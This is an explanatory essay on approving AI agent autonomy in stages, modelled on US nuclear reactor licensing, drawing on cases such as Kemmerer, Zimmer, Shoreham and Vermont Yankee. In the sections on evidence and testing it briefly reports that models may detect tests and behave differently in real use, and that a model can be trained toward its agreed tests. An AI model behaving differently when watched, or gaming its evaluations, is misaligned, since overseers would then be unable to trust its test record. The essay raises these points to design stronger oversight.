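# Approving AI autonomy in stages, on the model of nuclear reactor licensing

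## What is being compared: a reactor license and a step in AI autonomy

In most countries, a government regulator decides whether a company may build a nuclear reactor and then, usually years later, whether the company may run it. Some regulators also decide on each later increase in power. Each decision is based on its own evidence. Companies that use AI face a similar series of choices, because they tend to gradually expand what the software may do without asking a person. Whether an independent body could approve those expansions one at a time, as a nuclear regulator does with the stages of a reactor, depends on how similar the two cases are.

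### How a reactor works, as far as licensing needs it

A power reactor makes heat, which turns water into steam for a turbine. The fuel is usually uranium in sealed metal tubes. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split (fission), which releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, and the process continues as a chain reaction.

Engineers describe the chain reaction with k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. When k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself at a steady rate and the reactor is critical. This is the normal state of any reactor in steady operation, although the word sounds alarming. Operators adjust k with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and by other means.

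A reactor can be critical at any power level, from less heat than a kettle gives off to its full output of perhaps 3,000 megawatts of heat. The power level matters a great deal for safety because it sets how much heat the cooling system must carry away and how fast radioactive waste products build up in the fuel. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but after months at full power it is extremely dangerous.

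To shut a reactor down, operators insert the control rods, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. But the fuel keeps producing heat because its waste products continue to decay. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 percent of the earlier power, falls to around 1 percent within hours, and is still near half a percent after a day. In a 3,000-megawatt core, that means roughly 200 megawatts at first and more than 10 megawatts a day later. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the chain reaction stopped almost at once, but too little water reached the core, and decay heat melted about half of it. Being able to stop the chain reaction does not by itself make a reactor safe, so a regulator wants proof that the core can be cooled before the plant produces much heat.

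### Regulator, license and license condition

A regulator is a public body with legal power to permit, refuse and inspect an activity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the regulator for American reactors. GAIN's *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, a guide for reactor developers from a program at Idaho National Laboratory, explains that the company decides whether it wants a plant and where to put it, while the NRC decides whether the company has shown that the plant can meet the agency's requirements. No state, county or other federal agency can grant or refuse the license in the NRC's place, though some of them control other permits the plant needs.

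A license is a permission with written limits. According to GAIN, an American operating license specifies the full power at which the plant may run and allows the company to hold and use nuclear fuel. License conditions are requirements the company must keep meeting for the license to remain valid. Some are technical, such as keeping the plant in the configuration described in the company's safety analysis report, the document in which an applicant shows how the plant meets the safety requirements. Others are administrative. The company, not the regulator, remains responsible for finding and fixing safety problems.

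The legal standard is much less strict than zero risk. The NRC's process is meant to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (quoted in Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024), and both "reasonable" and "adequate" leave room for judgment.

### Why the approval comes in parts

American law under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 approved reactors in stages, rather than approving everything from the first concrete to full power after a single review of the design. The first contested reactor case under the Act tested this approach. A company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor (a type that makes new fuel as it runs) on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The regulator issued a provisional construction permit that allowed the company to build the plant but not to operate it. Labor unions sued, and in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961) the U.S. Supreme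 Court let the permit stand. The Court held that Congress had plainly intended a "step-by-step procedure" in which a company gets a permit, builds the plant and then requests a license, and the regulator must make a positive safety finding before any operation.

One reason for this order is that some facts do not exist yet when the company applies to build, such as whether the contractor followed the drawings, whether the equipment passes its startup tests and whether the operators know their jobs. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) notes that the permit requires a careful review of the site but only a general description of the reactor. According to IRDP, an online guide to nuclear regulation, the permit is based on the plant as designed and the license on the plant as built.

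The other reason is that the possible harm grows as the project advances. Construction can injure workers, but a reactor cannot release radioactivity over a city until it contains fuel, so GAIN treats fuel loading as the start of operation. The danger then rises with the reactor's power level and with how long it has run.

Together these are the reasons to split the approval into stages. At each stage the regulator learns something it could not have known before, while a mistake would still do less damage than at the next stage. Splitting the approval would protect nobody if the harm were as large on the first day as on the last, and it would only add paperwork if the regulator learned nothing new between stages.

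The Detroit case also exposed a weakness in splitting approval into stages. The appeals court that first heard the dispute, in an opinion that Justia reproduces, thought it "plainly probable, in a high degree" that a company with a standing construction permit would get its operating license too. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling, but the observation concerns people and money more than law. Once a plant is finished and paid for, the regulator faces pressure to approve it that did not exist before construction, and the later decision is useful only if the regulator can still refuse.

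### AI agents and handover steps

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person and chooses its own actions to reach it. It might search files, run code or send messages, then look at the result and pick the next action. When an agent makes a mistake, it may already have acted on it, whereas a chatbot's mistake is wrong text that somebody may or may not act on.

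Suppose a company's accounts department uses an AI agent to read incoming invoices, match them to orders and draft the payments. A clerk checks each draft and sends the payment. After some months, the company lets the agent send payments of up to €500 by itself, and the clerk checks only the larger ones.

That change is a handover step, meaning one defined increase in what an AI system may decide or do without a person's prior approval. The software can be identical before and after, but a person who could once catch an error before the money left can now catch it only afterward, perhaps when a supplier complains. The €500 limit restricts the possible harm, as the power limit does in a reactor license, but less than it seems to. At 200 payments a day, the agent could misdirect €100,000 in one day, and switching it off would not bring the money back.

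A handover can also happen without anyone deciding on it. A clerk who has seen two thousand correct drafts in a row may start pressing "send" without reading them. The agent then effectively decides what gets sent, even though it is only authorized to write drafts, and a procedure that checks only formal permissions will miss this.

### The proposal

In its strongest form, the proposal would let the range of actions an AI system may take without a person's prior approval expand only after a body that does not profit from the expansion decides to allow it, based on evidence gathered at the previous step.

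Permission would therefore be refused by default. Today a company that wants its agent to send payments changes a setting, and anyone who objects has to argue for changing it back. Under the proposal, the company would have to justify the change first, perhaps with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting). The body that decides would have no stake in the savings. The evidence would come from use and, for the payments agent, would include how many drafts the clerk corrected and how much each error would have cost if the payment had gone out.

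The argument for splitting approval into stages applies fairly well to AI as far as knowledge is concerned. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that people often learn what an AI system can do only after training, or even after release. A single approval before release would therefore rest partly on guesses, much like a single approval of a reactor before construction.

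It is less clear that one step tells you enough about the next. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior at full power from its behavior at half power, because the same physics governs both. The clerk's corrections show how the agent performs while somebody reads every draft, but not what a fraudster will do on discovering that nobody looks at invoices under €500. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* also reports a warning from David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports at the AI company OpenAI before he left, that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use. If he is right, a clean record at one step is weaker evidence than the same record would be for a pump or a valve. The proposal can still work, but only if the deciding body asks for evidence beyond good behavior in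 tests.

As of December 2026, no regulator is known to have the power to approve or refuse each increase in an AI system's autonomy. Instead, there are partial laws and bills, along with developers' own procedures.

### Who has compared AI with nuclear power

Plenty of people have, but they borrow different things from it, and most of them do not mean reactor licensing.

Some people who compare AI with nuclear technology have weapons control in mind. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide for governing AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have also compared the two technologies. A commentary, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), objects that this framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The objection is much stronger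 against treaties and inspectorates modeled on arms control than against licensing, which is a practical rule for a particular sector.

Others want the industry to police itself. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear firms set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on the institute's advisory board, recommends it as the model for AI. He warns that review by people who do not know what they are looking for can be worse than nothing, which is a fair challenge to any outside body that would judge AI systems. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also treats nuclear self-regulation as a model, but calls government regulation essential. But every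 nuclear plant already needed a government license when the firms set up their peer review, so their record is little evidence that peer review would work without licensing.

Robinson's own comparison with nuclear power is about working habits. The passages quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* concern layers of redundancy and careful planning, although the headline suggests he was talking about regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* says he did not discuss rules and regulations.

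A smaller group does look to the regulation of nuclear energy. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023) draws on it while calling the extinction risk behind many nuclear comparisons hypothetical and unproven, so a person can find the licensing model useful without expecting catastrophe. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) name the NRC's two approvals as one of three American precedents for AI, along with aircraft certification and drug testing. They discuss requiring approval before a model is trained, before its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are released, and before outside customers get access to it. Belfield sketches a similar scheme, in which a regulator approves large training runs in advance and later authorizes release. Both schemes cover the making and selling of a model, so a company that bought an approved model could still let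 its payments agent go from drafting payments to sending them without asking anyone.

The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators have jointly published principles for using AI in nuclear facilities. As *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents them, the amount of assurance should match both the system's autonomy level (how far it acts without human involvement) and the consequences of failure. That supports asking for more evidence as autonomy grows, but it does not set up a sequence of approvals.

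A few searches of preprints, news and the web found no proposal for reactor-style stages specifically for AI autonomy. The closest text is probably *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. Its appendix notes that in the United States even a testing reactor, which exists for research, needs both a construction permit and an operating license, and concludes that regulators can oversee a dangerous product long before anyone sells it. The report keeps this example out of its main chapters, partly because the harm from an accident at a testing reactor would usually stay more local than that from a toxic chemical in the air or water. For AI, it recommends that an independent board decide whether a system may be used internally, by whom and for what purpose. This resembles a license with conditions, except that companies would lead the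 scheme and the main decision comes when the system first enters use. Approving autonomy in stages would require a separate decision each time those conditions were loosened.

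## The first two decisions: permission to build and permission to run

Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets out how a company gets first a construction permit and then an operating license for a new power reactor. The US Code's *Construction permits and operating licenses* (2020), the statute behind Part 50, requires every construction permit to state an earliest and a latest date for finishing the plant. A company that misses the latest date loses the permit unless it shows good cause for an extension.

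The NRC's staff of engineers, scientists and lawyers reviews the application. The Commission, the small group that heads the agency (five members in March 2026), decides whether to authorize a permit.

### From application to construction permit

A company can start working with the staff before it applies. TerraPower, which is building the Kemmerer Unit 1 reactor in Wyoming, first sent in technical reports and white papers, and the staff assessed how ready its application was. The application was 14,000 pages long, according to the company's chief executive, Chris Levesque, in Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026).

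The central document, the preliminary safety analysis report, describes the site, the proposed design and the criteria the design must meet, and gives a first analysis of possible accidents. Once the staff accept the application as complete enough to review, they run two reviews at the same time.

In the safety review, the staff compare the report with the regulations. Where they find it insufficient, they question the company and audit its supporting work, and the company may revise the report. The staff then record their conclusions in a safety evaluation. In the environmental review, they compare the effects of building the plant with the effects of building it elsewhere or not building it, and they publish a draft for public comment.

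The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of technical experts, reads the application and parts of the staff's evaluation and gives the Commission a second opinion.

The last step before the permit is a hearing, which the law requires for every power reactor even if nobody objects. An uncontested hearing can consist entirely of written questions and answers. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) on Kemmerer, the commissioners explain that they ask whether the staff's review was sufficient and whether logic and fact reasonably support its findings. They do not repeat the technical analysis.

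Section 50.35(a) of the regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, covers applications with an unfinished design. The Commission may issue the permit if it finds that:

1. the company has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria, and has identified the major features that protect the public;
2. the missing technical information can reasonably wait, and the company will supply it in the final safety analysis report;
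3. the company has described any safety features that still need research, and will run a research program reasonably designed to settle the questions about them;
4. there is reasonable assurance that the company will settle those questions by the latest date for finishing construction, and that it can build and run the plant at this site without undue risk to the public.

So a safety question may stay open only if the company has named it, has a plan for answering it and has set a deadline before the plant could run. The fourth finding also requires the regulator to believe, on the evidence so far, that a safe plant is possible at this site, so the regulator can't treat construction as harmless and put off all thought about operation.

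### What Kemmerer's permit left open

Kemmerer Unit 1 is a good test of how much can wait, because the design is unusual. Liquid sodium, rather than water, will cool the reactor. The sodium will heat molten salt, which flows to storage tanks in a separate part of the site and makes steam there when the grid needs electricity. The reactor will produce 840 megawatts of heat.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
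| March 28, 2024 | TerraPower files the application |
| May 21, 2024 | The staff accept it for detailed review |
| October 2025 | The staff finish the environmental review |
| November 2025 | The staff finish the safety evaluation, and the advisory committee supports the permit |
| December 18, 2025 | The staff send their case for the permit to the Commission |
| January 2026 | TerraPower's subsidiary and the staff answer nine written questions |
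| March 4, 2026 | The Commission authorizes the permit |

Power Magazine reports that the technical review took less than 18 months, nine months less than the NRC first estimated. The company waited a little over 23 months from filing to authorization, including the weeks before the staff accepted the application and the months the Commission needed at the end.

The NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) lists seven research items that the company still had to work on. One concerns the heat exchangers, in which sodium and molten salt flow on opposite sides of a metal wall. If the wall fails, the two can react. The company plans to design the heat exchangers so that this either cannot happen or involves very little material, but they were only a concept when it applied. The staff accepted that and proposed a permit condition requiring the company to report on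 the research every year.

The accident analysis was also incomplete. A probabilistic risk assessment is a calculation of what could go wrong in a plant, how often, and with what result. TerraPower's assessment for the permit covered failures that start inside the plant's own systems, and the final version will add earthquakes, internal fires, floods and high winds. Without waiting for the earthquake analysis, the staff estimated how much radiation people could receive if several things failed at once, and the company then tightened its earthquake design rules.

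Three of the permit's six conditions concern research. The others require the company to map the bedrock in its excavations, tell the NRC when an internal panel meets to judge the final safety analysis, and name the people in charge of quality assurance. Those people must be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule pressures. The NRC staff wanted this in writing because the same people held key positions at both TerraPower and the subsidiary that holds the permit.

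The advisory committee also supported the permit, but it gave the staff a list of subjects for special attention at the license stage, including sodium fires, earthquake design, proof that the passive cooling works, and the size of the safety margins. These are central to whether the reactor will be safe. The commissioners accordingly wrote that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design." A company can ask the NRC to approve particular design features in the permit, which would give it more certainty, but TerraPower did not.

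The project already had funding, and some construction had begun, before this first decision. The federal government had offered up to $2 billion, and TerraPower had raised more than $500 million from private investors in 2025. TerraPower had also broken ground on the non-nuclear part of the site, and in May 2025 the staff granted an exemption related to building the steam and turbine area there. Anyone who designs a similar procedure should expect money to be committed and some work to begin before the decision on a permit to build.

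### From construction permit to operating license

The company finishes the design while it builds. At Kemmerer, the staff plan to follow design changes through required reports and inspections. The staff and the company agree that some changes, such as moving a piece of equipment into a lower safety class, would raise the question of amending the permit. The company then files the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant as built. The staff review it, the advisory committee reports again, and the staff add to the environmental review. People who oppose the license can ask for a hearing.

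Section 50.57(a), as given in eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, lists the findings for the license. Next to those for the permit, they look like this:

| Subject | Construction permit | Operating license |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The company has described a proposed design and its main criteria | The plant will operate as the completed application, the law and the regulations require |
| Construction | Not yet begun | The company has substantially finished the plant in conformity with the permit |
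| Open safety questions | Research will settle them before construction ends | The final design gives reasonable assurance of safety |
| Risk to the public | The company can build and run the plant at this site without undue risk | Operation will not endanger the public, and the company will follow the regulations |
| The company | Technically and financially qualified to build | Technically qualified to operate, and financially too unless it is an electric utility |
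| Accident liability | No finding under section 50.35 | The company has met the rules on financial protection |

The NRC must also find at both stages that its decision will not harm national security or public health. It can license a plant to operate with a few construction items unfinished, provided that the license's conditions keep operation safe in the meantime. An applicant in a contested case can ask to run the plant at very low power for testing before the rest of the dispute is resolved.

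Under the statute, once the Commission has made the required findings and nobody has shown good cause against the license, the Commission "shall thereupon issue" one. The company has to prove its case at both stages, but once it has, the regulator cannot refuse just because it no longer wants the plant. This protects the company's investment to some extent. Anyone drafting a similar rule would need to make the findings cover everything the regulator might care about, because the regulator would have little room to object on other grounds.

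### The dispute over money already spent

In the Detroit case of 1961, the unions argued that the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, should have made the full safety finding before construction began. The appeals court agreed. The commission had found only that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. It had admitted that nobody had positively established whether this kind of reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release.

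The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough for a permit. Justice Brennan's practical reason was that reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve problems during construction that had looked insoluble beforehand. Requiring a full finding at the start would have demanded answers that did not exist yet, or kept the company from doing the work that could supply them.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought this ignored how agencies behave. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." The company wants to rescue its investment, and no agency wants to be known for producing an expensive plant that sits unused. When Congress debated the law in 1954, Senator Hubert Humphrey had likewise feared that once the agency had allowed construction, it would come under considerable pressure to allow operation.

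Brennan answered that the agency had no authority to consider the investment. The company and the government had both conceded this, and the company had known from the beginning that it was building at its own risk. The industry had complained to Congress that a company could build a plant and then be unable to get a license, but Congress did not change the bill.

The concession settles what the regulator may write in its decision, but it does little about what Douglas described. An official who leans toward approval because the plant is already built will find the evidence of safety a little more convincing, or will read an unclear rule in the company's favor, without giving the finished plant as a reason. Two American plants provide evidence on whether this happens.

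### Zimmer: a nearly finished plant and no proof of quality

The Cincinnati Gas and Electric Company received its construction permit for the William H. Zimmer plant in Moscow, Ohio, in 1972. In early 1981 the NRC investigated complaints from present and former workers and from the Government Accountability Project, an outside group. According to the NRC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982), the investigators found violations of 12 of the 18 federal criteria for quality assurance, the checks and records a builder uses to show that the work matches the design. They also found false quality documents and harassment of the company's quality inspectors. The company paid a $200,000 penalty and agreed to examine what it had built.

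By September 30, 1982, the company had recorded about 4,200 deviations from requirements during the examination and had decided what to do about only 800 of them. Workers were redoing roughly 70 percent of the structural welds, although the reviews to determine which welds and beams were acceptable were unfinished. About 100 welders had to requalify because their qualification records were inadequate. On November 12, 1982, the Commission stopped all safety-related construction at the plant, which it called a facility "of indeterminate quality."

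By then, according to the trade-journal article *Zimmer conversion is one of a kind*, the owners had finished 97 percent of the Zimmer plant and spent $1.7 billion, but needed another $1.8 billion to meet NRC standards. In January 1984 they decided to convert it to coal for a further $1.7 billion. Power Magazine gives a slightly lower figure of $1.6 billion spent, up from $240 million. *Zimmer cancellation looms; CG and E mulls its options* reports that the engineering firm Bechtel estimated $3.1 billion for the finished nuclear plant, rather than the $3.5 billion that the first article implies. The coal plant produced its first electricity around the end of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Fires Up* (1991), which attributes the conversion to rising costs and doubts about getting a license.

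Zimmer is evidence against the strong version of Douglas's objection, because the NRC stopped work there even after the owners had spent more than $1.5 billion. The owners also seem to have compared what each option would still cost, and the figures were close: $1.8 billion to finish an 800-megawatt nuclear plant that might not get a license, or $1.7 billion for a 1,300-megawatt coal plant that did not need one.

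But the case is weaker evidence than it looks. The NRC suspended construction and never had to refuse a license for a finished plant. It acted nine or ten years after the permit, and the investigation began with complaints from workers and an outside group, so ordinary inspections had not been enough. The NRC acknowledged in the order that its inspectors cannot themselves check every part that matters for safety. They depend on the builder's records. At Zimmer those records were so poor that much of the remaining cost would have gone into finding out what had already been built.

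### Shoreham: a license for a plant that would not run

The Long Island Lighting Company's 809-megawatt Shoreham plant got further. LIPA's *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed*, a timeline by the state authority that later took over the plant, puts the company's original estimate at $65 million and the final cost at nearly $5.5 billion. LIPA says the plant was completed in 1984, while the Los Angeles Times (1988) says 1983, probably because they define completion differently.

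Some of the cost came from changing the design during construction. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* describes how workers tore out equipment they had already installed, often disturbing other equipment in the process. A company that starts building with an unfinished design bears this cost even if the regulator never refuses anything.

The plant then failed over its evacuation plan, which had little to do with the reactor. State and local officials refused to approve the plan, arguing that people could not get off Long Island safely in an accident. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that the NRC at first refused to issue an operating license without their approval. Then it eliminated the rule that required state and local governments to take part in the plan. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 4 to 0 for a full-power license,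 and the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* notes that Shoreham was the first American plant to get one with an emergency plan written by the utility.

It made no practical difference, because the company had agreed six weeks earlier to sell the plant to a state agency for one dollar (Lochbaum, *Fission Stories #74*, 2012). Shoreham had run only for tests, never above 5 percent power. In June 1992 the NRC approved plans to dismantle it (Los Angeles Times, *NRC OKs Plans to Dismantle Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, 1992).

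The sequence fits Douglas's prediction fairly well. When a finished plant worth billions could not satisfy a rule, the regulator dropped the rule and issued the license. This does not prove that the money caused the change, since the NRC could reasonably have thought that a state should not be able to block a federal license by staying away from the planning. Still, if money already spent does put pressure on a regulator, the effect would more likely appear as a changed requirement than as an open admission.

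The state of New York stopped Shoreham. It had not issued the construction permit and did not have to defend it. The shape of Long Island was also known when construction began. The NRC tightened its emergency-planning rules only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so nobody could have applied the later standard at the start, but somebody could have asked whether people would be able to leave. A regulator should leave a question for the second decision only if building the plant will help to answer it. Building the plant does not help to answer a question about geography, so waiting only means that more money has been spent by the time the answer comes.

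### The combined license: most of the decision first

The NRC issued Part 52, a different answer to the problem, on April 18, 1989, two days before the date Lochbaum gives for Shoreham's license. It added other routes alongside the two-step procedure, according to the NRC's *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007). A company can now apply for a combined license, which the eCFR defines as a construction permit and an operating license in one, with conditions. Its application can also refer to a site or a standard design that the NRC has already approved.

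Under this arrangement, the NRC reviews the safety of the plant's operation before construction starts. The combined license lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion, the result that counts as a pass. For a cooling pump, the criterion might be a minimum flow measured after installation. The company carries out the tests during construction and reports the results, and NRC inspectors check some of the work. The company may load fuel only after the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria.

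The second decision still exists but is much narrower. According to an NRC paper on the 1989 rule, opponents can get a hearing after construction only if they make an initial showing that the plant fails one or more criteria, and some issues are exempt even then. Anyone who thinks the criteria themselves are inadequate must file a separate petition with the agency.

This answers part of Douglas's objection. The regulator sets the pass mark before the company spends money on construction, when it is easier to be strict. If the pump later delivers too little water, an official who wants to be lenient has to change a published number or accept a failed test, and either is more visible than a generous reading of "reasonable assurance." The company also benefits, because once it has built the plant, nobody can reopen the whole safety case.

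The NRC issued a combined license for Vogtle 3 in Georgia in February 2012, and in August 2022 it made the finding that allowed fuel loading. The plant was connected to the grid in 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. The procedure worked as intended, because the company got through a long and troubled construction project without a second full licensing case.

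The project was still expensive and risky for investors. Michigan Public (2017) reported billions of dollars in overruns and delays at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina. Westinghouse, which was building the reactors in both states, went bankrupt, and the South Carolina utilities abandoned their plant. Although the nuclear license in Georgia was secure, the power company and the state's utility regulator still had to decide whether to continue, weighing the money already spent.

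The combined license also requires much more design work at the start. One can only write an acceptance criterion for equipment whose job and limits are known, so writing one for Kemmerer's heat exchangers would have been hard. This is probably one reason the two-step procedure has survived. The NRC's newer Part 53, also in eCFR, again lets a company get a construction permit with a preliminary design if it has a plan for the remaining research.

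### An AI developer that has already paid for its training run

Suppose an AI developer spends $300 million on a training run, the long computation that sets a model's weights. It wants to sell the model to companies like the one with the invoices, for use in agents that send payments without a clerk.

An outside body would make two separate decisions. It would first decide whether to allow the training run, based on the developer's plan. The plan would describe the model, the handover steps the developer has in mind, the known dangers, and the questions that only training can answer, with a method and a deadline for answering each. The body would not yet approve any payments. After training, the developer would file a full safety case for the actual model, and the body would decide whether to let it run.

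Douglas's objection applies here too, since the developer will have $300 million at stake when it comes back. But a refusal would usually cost the developer less than it would cost a reactor's owner. A reactor can't sell electricity without an operating license, but a model that isn't allowed to send payments can still draft them for a clerk to check. If the steps are small, each refusal takes away only part of the model's value, so the body should find it easier to refuse. That advantage disappears if the developer has promised its investors the income from the last step.

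Building and running are harder to separate for AI, however. A finished reactor without fuel cannot release radioactivity, but a trained model can act as soon as somebody connects it to tools, and the developer has to run it to test it. A training permit would therefore need conditions on who may run the model before the second decision, with which tools, and on whose systems. Without them, the permit would cover the training computation but not the first period in which the model could do damage.

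The Zimmer case suggests another condition: the developer should keep records of its training data, changes and failed tests from the first day, and an outsider should check some of them during the training run. Although engineers can examine a doubtful weld years later, at some expense, nobody can reliably work out everything that went into a model from its finished weights. A developer with poor records may therefore be unable to fill the gaps, however much it spends.

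As with the combined license, the developer and the outside body would agree on the tests before the run. They might set the highest acceptable share of wrong payments, for example, and specify how the agent must respond to a forged invoice. The developer would know what it has to achieve with its $300 million, and the outside body would find it harder to lower the standard later without anyone noticing.

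There are two problems with doing this for AI. The first is that a model, unlike a pump, can be trained for its test. A developer can use training material that resembles the agreed tests, perhaps without meaning to cheat, and the result is then a weaker guide to how the model will handle real invoices. The body could reduce this problem by agreeing on the subject and the pass mark in advance and keeping the test cases secret. The second problem is harder. If people discover some of a model's abilities only after training, as Belfield observes, a list written before training will miss some of the dangers. Under the 1989 rule, a complaint that the list is inadequate goes into a separate petition. For AI, it would make more sense to withhold approval until somebody has dealt with the complaint.

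The choice between the two arrangements should depend on how much the body already knows. When it reviews a new kind of model, or the first agent in a new line of work, it will not know which tests to write, so two full decisions are worth the extra uncertainty for the developer. After reviewing several similar models, it will have seen how they fail and can write most of the tests before the next developer pays for a training run.

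## Raising power in steps: tests, hold points and who releases them

An operating license usually allows a reactor to run at full power, but operators raise the power over several months, stopping at set levels to test the plant. Engineers call this process power ascension. A plateau is a level at which the power stays constant for testing. A hold point is a stage that the operator may not pass until a named party has reviewed the results and released it. In some countries that party is the regulator, and in others it is usually the operator's own staff.

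### From tests without fuel to full power

The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes a startup program that the agency's staff would accept. A company may use another method if it can justify it. The program runs in this order:

1. Before there is any fuel in the reactor, workers test pumps, valves, alarms and emergency equipment. Companies have typically planned at least nine months for this.
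2. The crew loads the fuel in small increments and counts neutrons throughout. It compares the counts with predictions and stops if the core responds unexpectedly.
3. The operators bring the reactor to its first criticality by slowly withdrawing control rods and, in some designs, diluting a neutron absorber in the water. They predict beforehand at what point the chain reaction will sustain itself.
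4. At low power, normally under 5 percent, they measure how strongly the control rods act and test equipment that needs real heat from the core.
5. They raise the power in steps, with the main tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.

Companies have typically planned at least three months for fuel loading and the tests that follow. The NRC asks them to arrange the tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. Starting at low power also makes repairs easier, because fuel that has produced little power contains few radioactive waste products.

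### What happens at a plateau

The operators first calculate the reactor's actual power from the heat the water carries away, then adjust the neutron instruments to match. They check how evenly the core produces power, look for leaks, vibration and unexpected radioactivity, and carry out the tests planned for that power level.

Some of these tests disturb the plant on purpose. At 10 to 20 percent power, operators cut off the turbine generator and the outside electricity supply together. At 50 percent, they push a single control rod fully into the core. At full power, they disconnect the generator from the grid, so the turbine suddenly loses its load.

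Engineers write the acceptance criteria for each test in advance, with an allowance for measurement error. They predict how the plant will respond to a disturbance using realistic values instead of the pessimistic ones from the accident analysis, which makes it more informative to compare the prediction with the result. If a pump delivers far more water than predicted, nobody is in danger, but the engineers' model of the plant is wrong somewhere, and they use related models for accidents they can't stage.

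Before raising power, the team extrapolates its measurements to the next level. For example, it estimates how close the hottest fuel would come to being covered in steam, which cools much less well than water. The operators also reset the automatic shutdown to trigger no more than 20 percent above the next level's power, in case they overshoot.

A failed test does not automatically stop the program. The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections*, a procedure for inspectors at reactors like Vogtle 3, lists what may follow when a result misses its criterion: the company may have to change the design, ask the manufacturer to evaluate the difference, or restrict how it runs the plant. Inspectors check that the company has resolved the problem and repeated the test where necessary. The company may also keep equipment that does not perform as predicted if it justifies this in its startup report. The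 quality of that justification and the competence of its reviewers therefore matter as much as the criterion.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, went through such a program at its Watts Bar 2 reactor in 2016. Larson's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* reports more than 40 required tests, with pauses at 30, 50 and 75 percent power. The operators deliberately tripped the reactor and the turbine to test the safety systems. A transformer fire in the switchyard stopped testing on August 30. The reactor's systems responded as designed, but TVA had to replace the transformer and finished the last test a month later. It then had to run the unit at full power for at least 20 days before declaring it ready for commercial operation.

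### Who releases the steps in the United States

The NRC recommends hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of full power for pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, but it doesn't normally approve each pause or each new power level. Instead, people chosen by the company evaluate the test results and let the program continue. In the NRC's *Initial Test Program*, the staff review TVA's plan for a new reactor at Clinch River, under which a supervisor of the test program approves the test results. The staff found this acceptable for a construction permit.

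The operating license already covers full power. The later steps are mostly license conditions and commitments that the company carries out under inspection. For an AP1000, NRC inspectors examine at least four startup tests, which takes an estimated 320 to 480 hours per reactor. They read the procedures, watch the tests and check the results, but they are not allowed to ask the company to delay a test until they arrive. The company can keep raising power unless the NRC orders it to stop.

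One exception is the low-power route for contested licenses (eCFR section 50.57(c)), which allows testing at up to 1 percent of full power while a hearing continues. The company can also ask for further operation short of full power. If somebody objects, the presiding officer must first decide the disputed points that are relevant to the requested operation, so an objection that matters only at full power need not prevent testing at 1 percent.

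After Three Mile Island, the NRC also commonly issued a license limited to 5 percent power and decided on full power separately. Shoreham ran its tests under such a license. The rules let the agency grant one before deciding whether the off-site emergency plans were adequate, because a new core at such low power contains little that could harm people miles away. This is the closest American practice has come to requiring a new approval before a plant raises power, and the regulator asked for less evidence at the low-power stage because the risk was lower.

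### Vermont Yankee: stopping twice on the way up

Another exception is the uprate, an increase in an old plant's rated power. Entergy, which owned the Vermont Yankee plant, applied for one in September 2003, and the agency granted it on March 2, 2006 (NRC's *Issuance of Amendment Re* (2006)). The amendment raised the limit from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts of heat, 120 percent of the original power.

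The main worry was the steam dryer, a structure above the core that removes water droplets from the steam. Raising power makes the steam flow faster, which can make the dryer vibrate until it cracks. According to the NRC, this had happened at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, where the higher power also damaged relief valves. A license condition therefore required Entergy to monitor the dryer at Vermont Yankee and act promptly on what it found.

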